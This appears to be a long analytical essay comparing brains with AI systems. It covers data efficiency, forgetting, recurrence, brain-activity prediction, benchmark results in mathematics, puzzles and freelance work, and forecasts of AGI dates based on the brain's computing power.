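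The usual test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's majority answer scores 96%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BabyLM models reached 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. A network trained on about as many words as a child encounters can therefore come close to an individual person on ordinary grammar.

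Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "the dog that can swim is barking" into a question, a speaker has to move "is", although "can" comes first. Children get this right after hearing few examples. Models trained on up to 50 million words did barely better than chance on such questions, and one model trained on ten million words scored only 65% on a wider set of constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples. The models also had an advantage over children because they were usually trained on the same text several times, and ten passes through 100 million words, for example, expose a model to a billion words.

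Language models trained on little text lag further behind in knowledge of the world than in grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the scores, on 8 September 2026, of ten leading models trained on 10 million words. They scored from 67% to 73% on grammar, below the earlier record, which was set in a year when models could reread their training text without limit. On everyday physical knowledge they scored from 36% to 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. The top model, which an AI research system had developed largely by itself, scored 42.25 points overall, only slightly ahead of the best outside entry at 41.80.

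Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard in home videos from 20 families. A model trained on all the families' speech together scored 67% on a grammar test and 50% on world knowledge, which is no better than guessing. But the transcripts came to only 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words), a small fraction of what a child hears. They also leave out everything the children saw and touched, which can teach them facts about the world, such as that a dropped cup falls.

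Part of the gap may therefore come from training on text alone. Adding pictures has not closed the gap so far. In the 2025 competition, the only entry in the category for text and images scored below the organisers' models. Blind children learn to speak, so sight can't explain the whole gap.

The algorithm clearly affects how much a model learns from a given amount of text. A standard GPT-2 model, which learns by predicting the next word, scored 75% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, after training on 100 million words. ELC-BERT, a modified design that learns by filling in hidden words, scored 80% with a tenth of the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new designs and training objectives helped most, and that in the text-only categories, entries that used more computing power did not clearly do better. The result on computing power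 is hard to explain if slow chips are the obstacle. But progress has not been steady. In the 100-million-word category, the best new model averaged 39.0, while the previous year's winning design averaged 43.5.

Evolution also gives children a head start, but the genome limits how large it can be. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The genome therefore can't encode anything like the contents of a trained model, but it could encode a better learning rule and useful initial wiring. This again suggests that the difference is mainly in the algorithm.

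The data gap makes AI more expensive but not less able at skills that people have written about at length, because the trillions of words it needs exist. The gap matters more when a job is new and examples are few. A large language model can often learn a task from a handful of examples in its input, but Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. With present methods, learning quickly from a few examples seems to depend on a lot of slow learning first.

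### Learning without forgetting

Most language models stop changing their weights once training ends, while people keep learning at work. One reason is that training a network on something new can damage what it already knows, which researchers call catastrophic interference. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If the bear injures its ear and smells the salmon but hears nothing, it should change only what it expects to hear.

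Suppose the sight of the river is an input of 1, which reaches a middle unit through a weight w. The middle unit predicts the sound through a weight a and the smell through a weight b. All three weights start at 1, so both predictions are 1, but the correct values that day are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. With a step size of 0.2, backpropagation lowers w and a to 0.8 and leaves b at 1. At the next visit, the predicted sound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The predicted smell also falls, to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the bear expects less salmon even though its earlier prediction of the smell was correct.

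Song and colleagues think the brain avoids much of this by changing its activity before its connections, a principle they call prospective configuration. In the example, the middle unit first settles at 2/3, the value that best fits both the sight and the actual outcome. At that level the predicted smell would be too weak, so the rule raises b to about 1.04 while lowering w to 0.93 and a to 0.91. The next predictions are 0.85 for the sound and 0.97 for the smell. Each point of improvement in the sound prediction worsens the smell prediction by 0.17 points, compared with 0.56 under backpropagation.

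In simulations, the method also learned faster in a 15-layer image network and did better when tasks came one after another. These networks were small compared with a language model. Each update takes extra calculation on a digital chip because the simulated activity has to settle first.

Brains have a second form of protection in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that stores events after a single experience. *Position* (Park, 2026) describes how one part of the hippocampus represents each event with a small set of active cells, which reduces the overlap between memories. If two memories each used a random 2% of the cells, they would share only about 2% of their cells, compared with half if each used a random half. Another part links the active cells, so that a fragment, such as the word "summer", can bring back a whole day at the beach. Many neuroscientists think the hippocampus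 then replays recent events during rest and sleep, so that the cortex can learn them gradually alongside older memories.

Engineers can imitate replay by mixing old examples into the new training data. This works, but training on old examples again takes time and computing power. A newer method is closer to the way the hippocampus uses few cells. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then tested it on older questions. Its score on the older questions fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The newer method gives the model a large table of memory slots and changes only the ones most specific to the new facts. With it, the model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other methods, and its score on the older questions fell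 by 11%.

That is a large improvement, but people learn new things thousands of times. If each round of learning erased 11% of what remained, ten rounds would leave 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. Yang and colleagues instead trained a model on new relationships while holding its predictions on ordinary text steady. Both runs beat ordinary continued training, though the overall score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25. They also found that a network could recover its old score on familiar items but still fail to apply the same skill to new ones, so simple tests of forgetting may miss some of the damage.

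Another way around the problem is to leave the weights unchanged and save information outside the network, in files or a database that the model can search later. Nothing gets overwritten, and a computer can keep far more notes than a person. But the model has to find the right note and fit it into its input, and some things are hard to write down, such as how to play the piano, which takes practice.

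Park argues that training a language model resembles the way people acquire habits, and that AGI needs something like the hippocampus to plan and reason. The claim about reasoning is hard to reconcile with the original proofs that AI systems have produced. It is more convincing that an AI would need something like a hippocampus to do most jobs. People with a damaged hippocampus can keep their language and general knowledge, as Park notes, but someone who couldn't remember last week would struggle in most jobs.

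Digital hardware doesn't cause this forgetting. Unlike a brain, a computer can save an exact copy of a network before changing it and keep every old example for replay. Running many copies that have each learned different things is expensive, but engineers would need better algorithms even if it cost nothing.

### Time and feedback

Brain circuits are full of loops, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next and continues even without new input. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers lack these internal dynamics. They track word order by attaching a position to each word, but they don't track how much time has passed. ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran a separate program to time the delay.

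The lack of loops also limits how many steps a transformer can do in sequence before it answers. A transformer with 100 layers does 100 steps before producing the first piece of its answer, however hard the question is. One task that shows this limit is tracking five cups through a series of swaps. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the final arrangement straight away for every series, however long. Writing down the arrangement after each swap makes the task easy, because each written line becomes part of the input for the next.

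In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve any problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm if it can write out a polynomial number of intermediate steps. The proof applies to idealised transformers and shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are now standard, and a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) can do up to a million steps in sequence.

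A language model reads back the text it generates, but this loop is slower and narrower than the ones in the brain. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, each piece carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), much less than the thousands of numbers in the layer that produced it. Attention makes up for some of this by letting the model use the numbers it calculated for earlier pieces when it produces later ones. Tools fill other gaps. For example, a model can easily time a wait by calling a program that reads a clock, which is far more accurate than a person counting seconds. Controlling a robot's hand is harder because the model has to react while the world is changing.

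The chips don't cause any of this, since engineers ran recurrent networks, which do have loops, on similar chips and commonly used them for speech and language before 2017. These networks were hard to train because the error signal has to travel back through every time step. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.003% is left after 100 steps, and if the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold. Transformers avoid this problem. The Transmitter reports that transformers' high energy use is one reason researchers are looking again at recurrent designs such as Mamba, though these often have little in common with brain circuits either.

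### Predicting brain activity from network activity

Brains also seem to resemble language models in predicting upcoming words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers measure how surprising the actual word is as −log₂p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A word with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10. People tend to read surprising words more slowly. Bazin and colleagues note that this measure helps predict reading times, eye movements and brain activity, which is evidence that the brain makes predictions too.

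Other studies use the network's internal activity. Researchers record people's brain activity as they read or listen, run the same text through a model, and fit a formula that converts the numbers in one of the model's layers into the brain signal. They then test the formula on recordings not used for fitting. *The neural architecture of language* (Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models in this way. The best predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. Explainable variance leaves out noise, so the share of the total variation predicted was smaller. If only 20% of a signal's variation were explainable, a model that predicted 20% of the variation would get a perfect score. In vision, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014 that a network built to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variance in a high-level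 visual area of monkeys.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object that good predictions don't show that a network works like a brain. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like cats usually have cat fur too. A network that recognised cats by their fur could therefore predict the activity of a brain that recognised them by their shape. Researchers can detect this difference only by varying shape and texture separately, and the datasets behind the prediction scores rarely do this. Bowers and colleagues say networks explain almost none of the results of psychological experiments that do vary such features.

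In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues ran one such experiment with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same design on pictures with scrambled textures, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. This supports Bowers's objection, since the original network relied mostly on texture where people relied on shape. It also shows that most of this difference came from the training pictures, because both networks had the same design and ran on the same kind of chip.

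The language results have a similar weakness. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined recordings that Schrimpf's group had used. Schrimpf's group had split each recording at random, so the moments used for testing were right next to those used for fitting. Because brain signals change slowly, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted them better than the language models did. With a fairer split, each sentence's length and position, together with the fixed meanings of its words, explained most of what the models could predict in the main dataset.

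The high scores are therefore only weak evidence that language models and brains share a mechanism, though they don't rule it out. Experiments that interfere with the mechanism, as Francioni's did with the dendrites, are more informative. An AGI wouldn't need to share the brain's mechanisms, but real similarity would strengthen the existence-proof argument. If a network with no biology in its design learned to understand sentences by the brain's method, it would show that a chip can do at least this part of the brain's work.

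### Separating the chip from the program

A mouse and a GPU differ in material, algorithm and experience, so comparing them can't show which one causes a difference in learning. Researchers can change the algorithm or the training while keeping the same kind of chip, and in several cases this has removed much of the difference. ELC-BERT needed less text, Lin's model forgot less, and Geirhos's network started to use shape. The remaining difference could still depend on something in living cells that takes too much computation to simulate, such as the chemistry that Chirimuuta emphasises, but no experiment in this section isolates such an effect.

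The comparisons are also biased, because nearly all of them use algorithms that people chose for running well on GPUs. If these algorithms do poorly, that is weak evidence about what digital hardware could do with a different one. The hardware would still affect the price of running it. If the brain's way of learning needed so many small, scattered updates that a B200 chip could run it at only 1% of full speed, matching a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, would take 50 chips instead of half of one. That is still affordable. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would take 5,000 chips and about 5 megawatts. The electricity would cost $500 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and most employers would find a person cheaper.

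## Where brains and AI systems succeed and fail

Laboratory comparisons rarely show whether a difference between brains and AI systems comes from the chip or the program, but when an AI system does a task on digital chips, that at least shows such chips can do it. By late 2026, AI systems had helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but the best systems still sometimes miscounted objects in pictures.

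### Mathematics

Language models used to be notably bad at mathematics, as the title of the LessWrong post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* suggests. They have since improved sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that professional mathematicians wrote the original 50 problems, which can take experts weeks. The record at that time was 13%. Epoch revised the test in June 2026, and the reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 43 problems in the new version, two of them public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems.

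OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. This could have given its models an advantage, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no clear sign of one. GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had every problem but not every solution. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest.

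FrontierMath problems have known answers, but AI has also contributed to new results. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the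 proof the next day.

Alpöge's part in the proof makes it hard to say how much Claude could have done alone. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems without human help on 68 unsolved problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The budget was $300 per problem, and each solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. This is far below 97.6%, but no person had solved any of the 68.

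### A predicted limit: unfamiliar puzzles

Models can learn from an enormous amount of written mathematics, so their success in it might not carry over to new kinds of problems. To test this, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles in 2019, which the nonprofit ARC Prize now maintains as a series. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* describes the puzzles as often hard for AI but relatively easy for many people. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version, at least two people had solved each task and the best public AI systems scored in single digits, but GPT-6 Astra now scores 95%.

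The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions or stated goals, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player finishes and how many actions that takes compared with a person. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, March 2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI systems. ARC Prize predicted that even an AI that could finish the games would still take more actions than a person, because it would need to explore much more.

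The prediction failed within about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%. At its highest effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize changed its scoring rules between the two dates, which raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The 99.9% score depended on OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the model could carry forward only its own written notes, its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is about $140 per game if it covered all 135 games in the series, and more if it covered fewer. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

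The human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each game. Most individuals did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at 25 of the games, of which 145, or 42%, ended in a complete solution. The median number of actions on each level also excludes people who failed to finish that level. GPT-6 Astra therefore did better than most of the people tested.

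### Paid work

Most jobs are less clearly defined than a puzzle or a theorem. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An AI system receives the brief and files and produces its own version. Human judges then decide whether that version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed more than 94% of the time.

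In October 2025 the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, succeeded on 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. So the model that solved nearly all of FrontierMath's research mathematics failed about four out of five projects.

AGI doesn't require matching a specialist in every field, though. Few architects could also produce an animated film, and one person attempting all 240 projects might score below 41.3%, although nobody seems to have tried this. In other ways the index is easier than a job. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Their projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork,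 the freelance platform they used.

### Easy questions, asked many times

An employer also needs to know whether a system will get simple things right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues included a question only if at least one of a panel of AI models got it wrong at least once and at least three of four people answered it correctly. They then added three close variants of each question, for a total of 544 questions in 136 families of four.

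Each of 18 models answered every question six times. On a single try, the top five were right 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter score measures how likely a model is to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 answers in all. Suppose that a model gets one question right five times out of six and never misses the other three. The chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

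C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A single mistake in 24 answers therefore reduces the score for that family from 1 to 1/3. The top five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

People make mistakes too. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the leading models did better than a typical person on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen the questions to make models fail. They did not give people the stricter test. If a person's mistakes were independent, 90.8% accuracy would mean getting 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). The real figure would probably be higher, because a person who understands a question will usually understand its variants.

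People and models also tend to fail at different things. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Models did best on mathematics and following exact procedures, where people did worst. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so what was easier for people was usually harder for models. Asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left one out or added one.

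### Altered images, invented facts and robots

An attacker can also alter a picture so that a network misclassifies it. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. This works because many tiny changes add up. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of about 150,000 numbers. If each number goes up or down at random by the same small amount, most of the effects on a weighted sum of the numbers cancel, and the total effect is typically about 387 times that of one change (387 is the square root of 150,000). If an attacker chooses whether each number goes up or down so that every change pushes the sum the same way, the total effect is about 150,000 times that of one change.

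Human vision is more robust, but not completely. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that some altered images also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't include such attacks, so high scores on it aren't evidence that current models can resist them.

Language models also invent facts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, found that every model tested gave wrong answers with high confidence. Their calibration errors, which measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, were above 70%. For example, a model that was 90% sure of its answers but right only 10% of the time would have an error of 80 percentage points. The best models now answer many more of the questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% using tools.

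There is less evidence about whether AI systems admit ignorance than about how much they know. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, against 12.2% for an earlier model. But this test seems to mainly measure false claims that a model makes about its own abilities. People also invent answers. When Kelly and colleagues included a question about an event that never happened, three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

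Physical skill is harder to compare. Chiel and colleagues cite Moravec's observation that chess is easy for machines, while many things people do without effort are hard for them. They also say that enthusiasts for self-driving cars underestimated what driving to work demands of a brain. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, up from 27.6% for the previous version. However, simulated objects don't slip, bend and break in all the ways that real ones do. Poor results with real robots would be weaker evidence against AGI than against a machine that could replace a plumber, because AGI as defined here covers only cognitive work.

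### Human limits and digital advantages

Brains have weaknesses that digital systems mostly lack. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. The task is more like consulting an open book than remembering it, but people can't hold a text that long in mind.

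People also read slowly, averaging 238 words a minute for English non-fiction in Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies. At that rate, a 100,000-word book takes about seven hours. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that a language model can take in several books in seconds.

People also perform worse when they are tired. Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer reported in 2000 that after 17 to 19 hours awake, people did as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, which is over the legal limit for driving in many countries. A language model's weights don't change over the day. But the model has a comparable problem on long jobs, because its input fills up and the software has to summarise earlier work. OpenAI says these summaries can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed.

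Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital systems have over brains. A computer can take in information, process it and produce output faster as hardware improves. It can also have a far larger working memory and memorise much of the internet. Engineers can move a program to a better machine, pause it for any length of time and resume it exactly where it stopped.

Digital computers can copy an AI model, including everything it has learned. Sending a one-terabyte model over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds, whereas training another doctor takes years. Identical copies can also learn together. Each can work on a different task and calculate how its weights should change, and every copy can then apply the average of those changes.

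Copies also share mistakes. In one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they came from three competing companies. Identical copies would presumably agree even more often, so asking a thousand of them would help little. Genewein and colleagues mention another possible drawback, suggested by Neil Lawrence: people may have developed deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on very little information, and a machine without that limit might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

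Speed and copying help most when a computer can recognise a correct answer. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, a thousand attempts have a 99.996% chance of finding at least one, and the proof checker Lean can pick it out. By contrast, no program can reliably pick the best of a thousand building designs. This may partly explain why AI has done so much better in mathematics than in freelance work.

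### A missing ingredient or a different route?

Some researchers take this uneven performance as a sign that AI lacks something essential and makes up for it with data and speed. Chiel and colleagues, for instance, think that no AI model attempts the "dynamical thinking" at the core of biological intelligence. But performance could also be uneven because AI is approaching general intelligence by a different route from evolution's and acquiring abilities in a different order. If AI does lack something essential, models should fail consistently at whatever requires it, and better versions of the same technology should keep failing.

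The results from *Humanity's First Exam* mostly don't fit that pattern. A model that couldn't count would fail all four questions in a counting family. But in 61% to 85% of the families where each of the 12 best models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Each of these models could solve at least one question in nearly every family.

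Vision provides the strongest evidence that AI systems lack something they need for general intelligence. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, more time to reason raised its strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures, but by only 3 points on vision. The model's initial processing of an image seems to leave out details that later reasoning can't recover. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions, which suggests that the weakness comes from something they share.

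Even so, the gap in vision is closing. The strict score for vision rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies publish little about how they made these improvements, so their engineers may have found a missing ingredient and added it. If so, a program on a digital chip can have that ingredient.

For digital computers, whether an ingredient is missing matters less than whether software can supply it. In March 2026, solving unfamiliar puzzles looked like a good candidate for a lasting limit, but it no longer does. Learning a job over many months is now a better candidate, partly because none of these tests measures it. The laboratory comparisons also pointed to this kind of learning.

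### What tests can show about general intelligence

Passing a test is good evidence of an ability only if the system hasn't effectively seen the answers. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about these older flaws in training. It scored 39% on a new set of flaws from June to August 2026. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, since an earlier model's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how well the model would do on flaws it hadn't seen.

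A system can get a perfect score without cheating and still make mistakes on other tasks of the same kind. If it fails at 1% of the tasks in some job, it has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 randomly chosen tasks without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰). A project with 100 such steps would go wrong 63% of the time, unless the system noticed and corrected its errors. And results on a random sample of one kind of task are weak evidence about other kinds. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, because the games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

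Failures are harder to interpret than successes. One model's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software around it was changed, with the same weights and chips. Someone who had seen only the lower score could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. A low score shows that one system failed under one set of conditions, and only repeated failure under many conditions would suggest a limit of digital computers.

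No finite list of tests could establish that a system can do the full range of human cognitive work, but nobody tests people that way either. Employers assume a capable person can learn most jobs because people regularly do. A comparable trial for AI would choose office jobs at random, give a system the same instructions and access as a new employee, and compare their work after six months. The trial would have to include jobs the system wasn't trained for, and the system would have to remember what its manager told it months earlier.

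## What the differences imply for AGI forecasts

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on all four premises. Someone who thinks chips can never do the brain's work at an affordable cost shouldn't expect AGI on chips at any date. Some of the best-known early forecasters treated computing power as the main obstacle. They estimated how fast the brain computes, worked out when a computer would be that fast, and expected machine intelligence to follow.

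### Dates from the brain's computing power

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, running at more than 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but nobody had a program that could give it human-level intelligence, then or in 2010.

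Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, but he allowed until 2029 for the software, when he thought a computer would pass the Turing test. A gaming card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022 did about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic, less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. Yet his date for the software looks more plausible now than it did in 2005. Moravec was too cautious about hardware and too hopeful about AI, so neither forecast suggests that the hardware and AI arrive together.

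In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a capable AI, not just to run one. Her target was "transformative" AI, with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, which is not quite the same as AGI. She made several comparisons with biology, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor treats the first 32 years or so of a person's life as one training run:

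10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A thousand B200 chips at full speed could do this in six days. The evolution anchor instead counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived during a billion years of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A billion B200s would need about 1.6 billion years. Three other anchors start from a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain, and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train. Their estimates were mostly above 10³⁰ FLOP.

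Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three neural-network anchors, 10% on the evolution anchor and 5% on the lifetime anchor. After projecting how fast computing would get cheaper and budgets would grow, she got a median date of around 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in a 2021 essay that evolution and engineers use computation differently. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts. In his view, AGI will need less computation as people learn more about building minds. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors are more useful as rough bounds than for predicting a year. That seems right for the upper end, since engineers are unlikely to search as wastefully as evolution did. But the lifetime anchor isn't a lower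 bound, because a better learning method than the brain's might need less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Training runs beyond the lifetime anchor

AI companies rarely disclose how much computation they use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is 100 times the lifetime anchor. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), it covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. Another forum member points out in a reply there that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

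Whether these models have had more training than a brain depends on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for a lifetime. At the low end, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would equal 10,000 human lifetimes, and at the high end it would equal one. These figures exclude both the evolution that produced the brain and the experiments engineers ran to develop the models.

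If the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right, AI companies passed the lifetime anchor some years ago without producing an AGI. That counts against the idea that this much computation is enough with any reasonable method. It is only weak evidence that silicon itself is a barrier, because today's networks also need far more data than a child does, and the laboratory comparisons mostly point to the algorithm as the cause. However, models trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP already do original mathematics. If AGI arrives before anyone trains a model with 10³⁰ FLOP, Cotra will have put most of her probability on figures that were too high.

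Kaplan's other data support Yudkowsky's point that the method matters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss. But they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and nobody could have predicted the gain from the number of synapses in a brain.

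### Current forecasts and what they mean by AGI

Most recent forecasters extrapolate trends in AI or ask experts for their judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, uses trends. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the earliest dates published with a method. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the AI Futures Project and LEAP with the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences.

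| Forecast | Date made | Forecasters | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | six authors | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | Benaich | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | expert and superforecaster panel | beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | median 2050 |
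| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | the same survey | people could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Forecasting platforms fall between the extremes. Longterm Wiki, an undated reference site, lists the Metaculus forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Metaculus's best-known AGI question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so it covers more than cognitive work.

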